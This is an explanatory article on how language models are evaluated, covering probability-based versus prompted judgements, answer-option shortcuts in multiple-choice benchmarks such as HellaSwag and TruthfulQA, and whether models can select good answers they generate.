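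Probabilities are also less reliable when measured over longer texts. The study includes the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary. In 90% to 99% of such cases, the models gave the word "beak" a higher probability after a sentence about the costume than after an irrelevant sentence. For the whole sentence, the figure was only 76% to 84%. Once a model has processed "beak", a yellow tail is no longer improbable. The later words can therefore hide the effect of the implausible one, so it is safer to compare probabilities at the implausible word itself.

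### Missing knowledge or a difficult question?

Hu and Levy explain the gap by saying that a question about language adds a task. To test whether a model knows that a plural subject needs a plural verb, researchers can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". They can also quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

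They tried three wordings of each question. The further a task and its wording were from predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the directly measured probabilities. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when the question showed both sentences of a pair instead of one at a time.

Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). They suggest that a model's probabilities for sentences reflect its competence and its answers to questions reflect its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the comparison. He argues that people can recover from mistakes if they have more time, whereas a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Hu and Levy reply that models can also correct errors when they are given worked examples or write out their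 reasoning, which would be hard to explain if the relevant knowledge were missing.

Hu and Frank (2024) turned the idea into a testable prediction in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They borrowed the idea from research on children, who often fail a test because they misunderstand the question or can't keep all the information in mind. Psychologists call these difficulties task demands. If they cause the gap, it should be widest in the least capable models and shrink as models improve. Weak models that lacked the knowledge should instead do equally badly on both kinds of test.

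The experiments used 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models predicted the last word of a short passage, either directly or after the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" In another, they compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models generally did better when measured directly than when asked, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But in the Pythia and OLMo families, the gap on the grammar task hardly changed with size, because none of these models did much better than guessing when asked.

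Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points during training. Its direct predictions of the last word soon stopped improving, while its answers to the question kept getting better. The model apparently learned to predict these words long before it learned to report its predictions.

The term "forced choice" can be confusing here. Hu and Frank count it as an easy format when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the listed answers, because the model doesn't have to write anything. They count having the model answer "1" or "2" as a demanding format.

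They admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. They judged a test undemanding if it resembled the model's training or narrowed down the possible answers. They didn't use the scores to decide this, so the argument isn't circular. But the argument doesn't identify what goes wrong inside a model that fails the question. Knowledge that a chatbot can't report is also of no use to someone who asks it which of two statements makes more sense.

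### What the probability of a sentence can reveal

Language models do not, in general, assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Some linguists take this as evidence against using probabilities to judge what a model knows about language. They argue that people can tell a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it, so a model that needs the comparison must differ from people in an important way.

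Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, published in January 2026, offer a different explanation. The probability of a sentence depends on two things: how likely anyone is to express its message, and whether the speaker expresses it correctly. In their model, m stands for a message, and g is 1 if the speaker follows the rules of grammar and 0 if not. The probability of a sentence s is then:

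P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

Suppose a speaker makes an error with a small probability ε, and there are K possible errors at each step. If P(m) is the probability of a message, the correct sentence for that message has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m). The same sentence with one particular error has a probability of about (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m). Dividing the first by the second gives K / ε, which doesn't depend on how probable the message is. If ε were 0.01 and K were 10, the correct sentence would be 1,000 times as probable as the one with the error.

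When two sentences say different things, the difference in their probabilities also reflects how likely each message is. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", probably because people usually talk about one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, because both depend on the same message. On matched English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

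The team then pooled all the sentences and tried five ways of scoring them, including corrections for length and word frequency. Given a random grammatical sentence and a random ungrammatical one, even the best method ranked the grammatical one higher no more than 75% of the time. That isn't far below 80%, but it means no cut-off score would reliably separate the two kinds of sentence.

Similarly, comparing the probabilities of texts is informative about their plausibility only when the texts are otherwise alike, and the options in an ordinary multiple-choice question usually aren't.

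### Newer models can do better when asked

Most of the models in these studies are now old. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compared the two methods in 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The test used sentences whose truth depends on which word is emphasized. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend and nothing to anyone else. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

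Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind, marking the emphasis with capitals, bold type, italics and so on. Every model did better than chance when scored by the probabilities it assigned. The small models did worse when asked which sentence was better, as earlier studies would suggest, but some of the larger ones did better. Across 17 models and two wordings of the question, asking was significantly better than using probability in five of 34 comparisons. Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time with the better wording, well above its score by probability.

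Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely put words in bold or capitals without a reason. Both sentences in a pair are therefore unlikely as output, which makes the difference between their probabilities less informative. When the sentences are part of the question, the model only has to read them.

To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of punctuation, which a model would be even less likely to write. Both methods became less accurate, but the accuracy of the probability method fell more, and asking the model was now significantly better in 12 of the 34 comparisons. This supports the explanation, though only for one feature of language.

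Pasternak's scoring also helped the models. Each pair appeared in both orders, and adding the two scores cancelled out any constant preference for the letter A or B. The earlier test made no such correction for MPT-7B's tendency to answer "1". This difference in scoring could account for some of the improvement since then, but it can't explain why larger models did better than smaller ones within Pasternak's study.

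*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more general reversal for scalar inferences, such as concluding from "some of the guests left" that not all of them did. Probabilities gave lower accuracy than questions in all the models except some of the smaller Flan-T5 models, which did poorly by either measure. In several cases, the two measures were unrelated or negatively correlated across conditions.

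It is less clear what we can infer about a model from a better answer to a question. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no sign that models use their own probabilities when they judge sentences. One could conclude that the judgements draw on facts about grammar and tell us little about how the model uses language. Pasternak suggests instead that asking tests how well a model understands text it reads, while probabilities test what it tends to write, so neither is the true measure of what the model knows.

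Probabilities therefore still have their old advantage in small models, but not in general. It is hard to check whether they have it in the strongest commercial models, because developers withhold the probabilities for most of them. OpenAI, for example, restricted access to one GPT-3.5 model's probabilities two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

Good results on one test of plausibility also don't guarantee good results on another. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used Turkish sentences in which a phrase could belong to either of two parts of the sentence. People chose one reading 65.2% of the time when common sense favoured it and 26.3% of the time when common sense favoured the other. A Turkish version of GPT-2 preferred that reading 30% of the time in both cases. A Turkish model with 1.5 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1, moved only from 50%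 to 60%. Both models are very small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

### When the plausible answer is wrong

A model can also pass many of these tests by recognising which words belong together. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) separates this from knowing what is possible. In one example, an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, which is unlikely but possible. In the other version, a brake gives the ticket, which is impossible even though "brake" is more closely related to "car" than "explorer" is.

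Yi-1.5-9B, a base model, gave the possible sentence the higher probability in only 23% of such pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the possible sentence described a typical event with related words, the same model did so in 96% of pairs. Its probabilities were more closely related to the subject matter than to whether the event was possible.

A fluent, sensible-sounding answer to a factual question can be a popular mistake. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA to test whether models give such answers. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people believe it causes arthritis, so text that follows such a question often says so.

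The best model in the original study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This fits the idea that models that imitate human writing more closely also repeat more of its common errors. But the comparison put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the team had tested many of the questions on it and discarded those it answered correctly.

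Those results are now dated and mainly concern models trained only to predict text. Developers have since trained models to give accurate answers, and in Laubrock's experiments post-training corrected the wrong judgments of several base models. TruthfulQA is also now a poor measure of progress, because its questions have been public for years and the wording of its multiple-choice options can give away the answer.

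Some wrong answers are tempting because they seem to follow from the question. Hu and Frank include a problem in which a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. On problems of this type, the larger base models strongly preferred the intuitive answer, even though they were better at predicting text. The smaller ones slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they gave even more probability to unusual answers that were neither.

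Logic allows a cleaner test because an argument's validity doesn't depend on how believable its conclusion is. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives two arguments with the same form. In the first, all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The second replaces "write essays" with "are professors" and concludes that some students are professors.

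Both are invalid, because the essay writers or the professors might not include any students. People often accept the first argument but are much less likely to accept the second. In an older study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form.

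Lampinen and colleagues gave new logic problems to people and to older language models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both groups were more accurate when believability and logic favored the same answer. They mainly erred by calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Unbelievable conclusions had less influence, and most people's and models' answers then depended more on the logic.

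The size of the effect depended on the difficulty of the task. The easiest task was to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". With an inference this simple, the models usually chose the logical ending even though it was false, and the subject matter made no significant difference to their accuracy.

A harder task used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Many people turn over the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. The puzzle becomes much easier when the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and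 "16". The cards to check in this version are "beer" and "16".

Three of the five models were significantly more accurate with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the other two showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. The models generally did better than the people, but their performance depended more on the subject matter.

These results show that a model's judgement of whether a conclusion follows can depend on whether it sounds true. They don't prove that the models could not reason, since people show the same effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) still found the effect in ten newer models when they answered directly. On its measure, where 0 means believability has no influence, the models scored from 0.063 to 0.418. Those from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families scored at most 0.218 and judged 81% to 91% of the arguments correctly.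 In all ten models, the effect shrank when they wrote out their reasoning first.

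## Can the right option be found without the question?

Unlike the texts in a minimal pair, the options in a multiple-choice question can differ in style and grammar, especially if a person wrote the right one and a machine wrote the others. A model might then pick the right option without using the question. To check for this, researchers hide the question and measure how often the model still picks correctly. This choices-only accuracy should be close to chance if the options contain no clues to the answer.

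The models that Lee and colleagues tested averaged 70.8% on HellaSwag when scored by the probabilities of the endings. This seems to be good evidence that language models recognise plausible continuations, provided the models had to relate each ending to the story before it.

### How HellaSwag got its wrong endings

An earlier benchmark, *SWAG* (2018), asked which of four sentences comes next in a video description. A language model wrote the wrong sentences, and the developers kept those that simple programs could not recognise by their style. BERT, an early Google language model, soon got 86.7% right. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained and tested BERT again without the descriptions, and it still got 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words of each ending, it got 60.4%. BERT had apparently learned, in large part, to tell human writing from machine writing.

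HellaSwag was their attempt at a harder test. Its passages are video captions and extracts from how-to articles on the website WikiHow, and the correct ending is whatever came next in the original. GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, wrote many possible wrong endings for each passage. The team chose among these by adversarial filtering, which works as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
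2. Train a classifier, in this case BERT, to tell real endings from generated ones in the training part.
3. In the test part, replace the generated endings that the classifier recognises easily.
4. Split the questions again and repeat with a new classifier until its accuracy stops falling.

Human reviewers then rated the endings, and the team replaced the generated ones that seemed realistic. One of the final questions describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that doesn't want a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. People got 95.6% of the questions right, while BERT got 47.3%, even after training on other HellaSwag questions.

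This procedure makes the wrong endings hard for BERT, but a better model may detect cues that BERT missed. Zellers and colleagues foresaw that future models might succeed by using spurious patterns, and they proposed building a new benchmark when that happened.

### HellaSwag without the story

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review the 10,042 HellaSwag questions that most people use for testing. Claude judged 39.7% of the passages ungrammatical and found nonsensical wrong endings in 84.5% of the questions. In 21.1%, it considered at least one other ending just as good as the official answer. These figures are only as reliable as Claude's judgement, but the team's main experiment doesn't depend on that judgement.

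In that experiment, the researchers removed the passage and kept only the endings, along with the opening words of the last sentence where there were any. Qwen2.5-32B, choosing from numbered endings, got about 70% right without the passage and 92% with it. When the researchers instead compared average log-likelihoods, it got about 62% right without the passage and 84% with it. Across all the models and both methods, 68% of the choices were the same with and without the passage. Replacing the passage with the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor" produced a similar pattern.

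Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the passage does not play a decisive role in about 68% of cases. That may go too far, since a model can reach the same answer either by using the passage or from the endings alone. Qwen2.5-32B missed 30% of questions when choosing from the endings alone, but it got about five in six of those right once it saw the passage, so it used the passage when it needed to. The experiment does show that most HellaSwag questions don't require the passage. A score of 92% is therefore weak evidence of common sense, as is the 70.8% average.

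The team released a cleaned version, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar, nonsensical passages, several good answers or large differences in length. They also removed questions that at least seven of ten models could answer without the passage. The smaller models scored below chance on the remaining questions, only 1,525 in total, when they saw only the endings.

### Training a model on the options alone

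Chizhov and colleagues' models weren't trained to choose from the endings alone. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and then tested it on new sets of options from the same benchmark. The last column uses the rescaling described earlier, in which 0 is the score for guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Rescaled |
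|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

The cleaned version of HellaSwag was easier to guess than the original. One possible reason is that the cleaning removed questions that untrained models could guess and left many whose most natural-sounding ending is wrong. A model can learn during training to avoid that ending. This would also fit the below-chance scores on GoldenSwag, because a model that scores below chance is still responding to some feature of the options.

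Machine-written distractors make the problem worse. If a person wrote the right answer and a program wrote the rest, any consistent difference in style gives the answer away. MMLU-Pro uses GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. Qwen3-4B's choices-only accuracy was slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though the extra options should make guessing much harder.

Mixed authorship can't be the whole explanation, though. Choices-only accuracy was 61% on a version of MMLU made with YourBench, a program that has a language model write the questions and all the options, including the correct ones.

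Correct and false answers sometimes differ in simple ways, such as length. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined HaluEval, a set of correct answers and false ones that a language model made up. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2. Their classifier used only six features of an answer, including its length and number of negations. Given a random correct answer and a random false one, it ranked the correct one higher 97% of the time.

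### The odd one out

People wrote the answer options in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but these options also contain clues to the right one. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. The options are that nothing happens or that you will die, drown, fall in love with yourself or fall in, which appears in two wordings. "Nothing happens" stands out as the only option without a dramatic consequence. Only one option can be right, and the two about falling in mean the same thing, so both must be wrong.

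This trick works only if a model sees all the options together. The developers originally scored each option separately by its log-likelihood, as they explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They had written many paraphrases to help grade free-form answers. Later, it became common to show models the whole list. In 2025, the developers released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer, so neither can be the odd one out.

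The 83% in the table comes from this new version. Namjoo and colleagues' six features alone were enough to classify 68.9% of its answers correctly as true or false. The most useful feature was the number of negations. According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is because the right response to a misconception is often "no".

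But part of the 83% may reflect knowledge, because many of the answers repeat the question. The full wording of the right answer about the lake, for example, mentions both the staring and the reflection. A model that knows staring at a reflection is harmless doesn't need to see the question to pick that answer. Choices-only accuracy therefore combines at least two things: clues in the wording and knowledge of the subject.

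Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most helped their classifier until it got only 52.2% right. On the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs, 14 models ranked in nearly the same order as on the full set. This is reassuring about the rankings, but the procedure removed only the clues that those six features measure.

### What models do with only the options

Models can often guess the right option without seeing the question, even with no special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models a few sets of options with the right letter marked, followed by a new set. They tested each model on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most frequent correct letter. The best result was 58.5% accuracy, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag.

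One of the three explanations the team tested was that the models had memorised which letter was right. The team showed them the real question but left the options blank or replaced all four with the correct answer, so only a model that remembered the letter could do well. None did much better than the simple strategy. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though a model could still have learned the answers in a different order.

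Next, the models judged each option on its own as true or false. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, they did worse than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they had been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one ending at a time.

Finally, the models had to guess the missing question from the options and then answer it. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. The researchers looked at 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 chose the right option and had guessed a question that one of the options answered. Its question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases, but never when it chose a wrong option.

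Newer models reconstruct the question more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), all 12 models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. The researchers read the reasoning that three models wrote before answering. When a model tried to guess the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. Written reasoning may not reflect what led to an answer, but the three models' explanations passed several consistency checks.

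Models also used cruder methods. One question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the bottle.

Choices-only accuracy doesn't show which of these methods a model used. The model could have used some knowledge of biology to work out that four options probably answer a question about food chains, or it could have picked the one thing that isn't found in a kitchen without knowing any biology.

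Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges and found that specialist knowledge alone can be enough to identify the right option. In a question about what a person under 14 may do independently, the right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor replaces "minor" with "various". Anyone who knows the Civil Code can recognise its phrase without seeing the question. Length, the crudest clue, is of little help, since always choosing the longest option would get only 27.8% right.

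Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, again seeing only the options, Haiku got 20.4% right, less than the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 got 51.5%. Most of the 18 models tested did little better than chance after a correction for each model's preference for certain answer letters, so clues in the options helped only a few strong models. As with GoldenSwag, removing the questions that some models could guess still left many that another model could.

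The problem disappeared in LEXam, another set of law questions. Its options have forms like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and are meaningless without them.

### Does a model use the shortcut when it sees the question?

High choices-only accuracy shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the question may not use it, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. A person who could guess the answer from the options might still read the question and work it out. Their model, Qwen3-4B, also had special training, which raised its choices-only accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41%.

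Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, designed a test in which choosing from the options alone doesn't help. They searched six sets of common-sense questions for pairs that could share the same two options but have different right answers. For example, "the sun" might answer one question and "the rain" the other. A model that uses only the options must get half of these questions wrong.

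They assembled 820 questions and gave them to 12 models from families such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma. With the question visible, the models ranked in almost the same order as on the original benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would mean an identical order). No model had ranked high mainly by using the shortcut, because such a model would have fallen far behind on the new set.

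This is good evidence about the rankings but weaker evidence about the scores. If all the models gained equally from the shortcut, their order would stay the same even though every original score was too high. The models are also old, and the stronger ones were already better at guessing from the options.

TruthfulQA's developers tried a different check, reasoning that if models were picking the odd one out, capable models should do better with the long list of options than with just two. Nearly all did better with two. But guessing scores 50% with two options and at most about 20% with the five or six in the original, so a model could gain a lot from the shortcut and still score lower on the long list. The developers also report very similar performance on both versions, which suggests that older comparisons between models remain usable.

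*BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models are much more accurate on questions they can also answer from the options alone. They might be using a shortcut on those questions, or the questions might just be easier. Models were, if anything, slightly less accurate on the questions that the paper's toolkit classified as containing shortcuts.

### When none of the options is right

Another approach keeps the question but replaces the correct answer with "None of the other answers". For example, a model might be asked for the capital of Australia and given the options Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". The last option is correct, but its wording has no connection to Australia, so the model has to reject each of the cities to choose it with confidence.

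Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made this change to MMLU and to a set of Spanish university entrance exams, and tested 16 models. Every model became less accurate, losing between 10% and 93% of its original score. An earlier version of the study, *None of the Others* (2025), gives the results for each model. These are some of them for MMLU in English:

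| Model | Original questions | Correct answer replaced | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models rely on recall and struggle to reason by elimination. The two models at the top of the table, which write out their reasoning before answering, lost the least. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini had similar scores on the original questions but were 25 points apart on the altered ones.

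The lowest scores point to another cause. A model that guessed at random would get about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9%, and five other models scored below 20%, so they must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers note that "none of the others" is a common option in tests but seldom the correct one. A model that has learned this pattern may choose the least bad city even if it can identify Canberra as the capital. The study has no human results for comparison, so it's unclear how much the change would affect people's scores.

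Memorised questions can explain only part of the losses. The Spanish exams had never been public, yet models lost an average of 50% of their score on them, compared with 57% on MMLU. The earlier version also treated small differences between original and translated questions as signs of memorisation. The 2026 version instead emphasises that the results hardly differed between the two languages.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested 11 models on questions whose correct answer had been removed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, but it gave a false answer to 31% of such questions from MMLU-Pro and 38% from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Qwen models gave false answers to at least 90% of the questions on every benchmark. Every model's error rate also differed depending on whether "none" was listed as an option or merely allowed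 by the instructions. The wrong answers were the same in both cases, so the format must account for some of the errors.

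## Can a model that writes good answers also pick them out?

People who can write a good summary of an article can normally recognise one too. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that AI models are different, because they can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it.

### A comparison with people

Their hypothesis compares a model with a person who is equally good at generating answers. For a task t, let g measure how well someone generates answers and u how well they do on a test of understanding. The hypothesis is:

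if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here ε is a reasonably large margin. A person who writes answers as well as the model does should do clearly better than the model on the test of understanding.

This claim is weaker than saying that models generate better than they select. In an invented example, a person and a model both write acceptable answers to 80% of questions, but the person picks the right option 95% of the time and the model 85%. The hypothesis holds because the model scores 10 points below the person at selection, even though it scores higher at selection than at generation.

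West and colleagues tested understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model chooses the right answer from several candidates. In interrogative evaluation, it answers questions about a text it has just written.

The selective tests ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 questions from each of 13 datasets. The tasks included continuing a conversation, summarising an article and answering common-sense questions. Crowdworkers judged whether each answer the models wrote was acceptable. They also judged the datasets' own human-written answers, to provide a human score for generation, and took the multiple-choice tests themselves.

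On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models was better than people at generating answers and worse at selecting them. On seven of them, both models were. When the workers compared answers directly, they often preferred GPT-4's to the human ones because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant and more informative.

On XSUM, a collection of news articles with short summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were summaries of unrelated articles. The team then made harder wrong options by swapping up to two names or similar details in the article and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version. With these options, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people's stayed high.

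That drop may partly reflect a preference for GPT-4's style rather than poor understanding. People wrote the correct summaries and GPT-4 wrote the hard distractors, so such a preference would have led GPT-4 to wrong choices. But the crowdworkers also tended to like GPT-4's style, and they still found the errors. Even if style drew GPT-4 to the wrong summaries, it evidently didn't check the details against the article well enough.

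### Different standards for writing and choosing

The generation and selection scores also used different standards. A written answer counted as correct if the crowdworkers found it acceptable, but in the selection test only the listed answer counted.

One of the questions is why Austin went to a bar and had a drink after a rough day at work. The dataset's answer is "Settle down". The model's answer is a long sentence about relaxing, forgetting the day's frustrations and perhaps finding company. A crowdworker could reasonably accept that answer or many others. To get the selection question right, the model has to match the dataset's choice, even if another option seems reasonable. A model could therefore score higher for generation than for selection without being better at generation.

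Comparing the model with people removes some of this problem, because people's answers were also judged by both standards. But the hypothesis is about a person who generates answers as well as the model does. The people who wrote the datasets' answers did not take the selection tests, so the study never measured both abilities in the same person. The human selection scores also came from a majority vote of three workers, which tends to remove individual mistakes.

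In the study's image experiments, Midjourney made the pictures and other programs judged them, so the results can't show that any single model fails to understand what it creates.

For interrogative evaluation, the language models wrote a text to fit an existing answer. With XSUM, for example, a model received a summary, wrote an article to match it and then had to pick the summary that fitted its article. The researchers used only texts that people had approved. The models often made mistakes about their own texts, and people who read the same texts did better. The researchers assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing, but did not test this.

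Some of the errors are debatable. In a small additional test, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house after years of saving money and "sketching designs". Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it answered once. The researchers marked this wrong because of the years of sketching, but the story describes only one sketch by Bob. They also marked GPT-4 wrong for concluding that the plumbing came after the walls and roof, because builders usually install plumbing earlier. The story mentions the walls and roof first, so GPT-4's answer is a fair reading here too. The researchers had looked for simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so these examples can't show how common such errors were.

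The study also found the opposite result when GPT-4 had to write texts that met exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as its third word, "beach" as its seventh and "math" as its tenth. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text met the conditions than at meeting them. This is one of several cases where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

West and colleagues suggest that training could explain the paradox. A model learns to reproduce text, and it learns to understand that text only as far as understanding helps it do so. It also learns from text by a vast number of people, so it may produce text that looks typical of its kind without getting each detail right. The researchers' experiments didn't test these explanations.

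### Choosing among a model's own answers

A model that reviews its own work has to choose among answers it has written, none of which may match the one in a dataset. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, therefore measured generation and selection on the same set of answers:

1. The model answers a question four times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. The researchers pick one of the four at random and mark it. This gives the generation score.
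3. The model sees all four answers and chooses the best.
4. The researchers mark the chosen answer in the same way. This gives the selection score.

They average both scores over all the questions and subtract:

difference = selection score − generation score

The difference is zero if the model's choices were only as good as picking an answer at random, and negative if they were worse.

The team tested 14 models, released up to early 2024, on four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematical word problems), TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, which tests how well models follow instructions. These are some of the results:

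| Model and benchmark | Random answer | Model's choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, TriviaQA | 37.1% | 20.2% | −16.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat, GSM8K | 42.5% | 36.6% | −5.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, TriviaQA | 53.2% | 56.4% | +3.2 |
| LLaMA-3 70B, GSM8K | 77.7% | 78.8% | +1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 69.2% | +2.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.3% | +0.7 |

LLaMA-2 7B's large loss on TriviaQA is partly due to the reply format. In 25.8% of cases, it didn't give a valid number from 1 to 4, so the researchers gave it the score of its worst answer. When they had it write out the chosen answer instead of a number, its selection score rose to 29.3% and the loss fell from 16.9 points to 7.8, although it still often gave invalid replies. Such replies were much rarer for most other models and benchmarks.

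The researchers also gave the LLaMA-2 Chat models more worked examples and, on two benchmarks, examples that explained the choice, but the differences remained small or negative. For LLaMA-2 70B Chat on GSM8K, tripling the number of examples changed the difference from −5.9 points to −3.9.

### Why a small difference can be misleading

Jiang and colleagues report that models selected answers significantly better than a random pick in only two of 56 tests, those of LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA. They conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them.

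This doesn't show that the two abilities are equal. A gain is not statistically significant when chance could plausibly have produced it. There may then be no real gain, or there may be one that the benchmark had too few questions to detect. LLaMA-3 70B's gain of 1.1 points on GSM8K amounts to about 15 of the 1,319 questions. MT-Bench has only 160 questions, so it could easily miss a modest improvement.

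The researchers count LLaMA-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo among their strongest models. In 14 of the 15 results for these four models, the chosen answers scored higher than ones picked at random. The results aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions. But chance alone would rarely produce so many gains, so these models probably did benefit a little from choosing.

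A small gain doesn't necessarily mean that a model chooses badly, either. Its choice matters only when some of the four answers to a question are right and others are wrong.

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions four times each. In one case, its answers to a question are usually alike, and in the other, they vary more. When two answers are right and two are wrong, the model picks a right one 80% of the time.

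| | Similar answers | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with four right answers | 75 | 60 |
| Questions with two right and two wrong | 5 | 35 |
| Questions with four wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| Score of a random answer | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Score of the model's choice | 79% | 88% |
| Difference | +1.5 | +10.5 |
| Score of a perfect choice | 80% | 95% |

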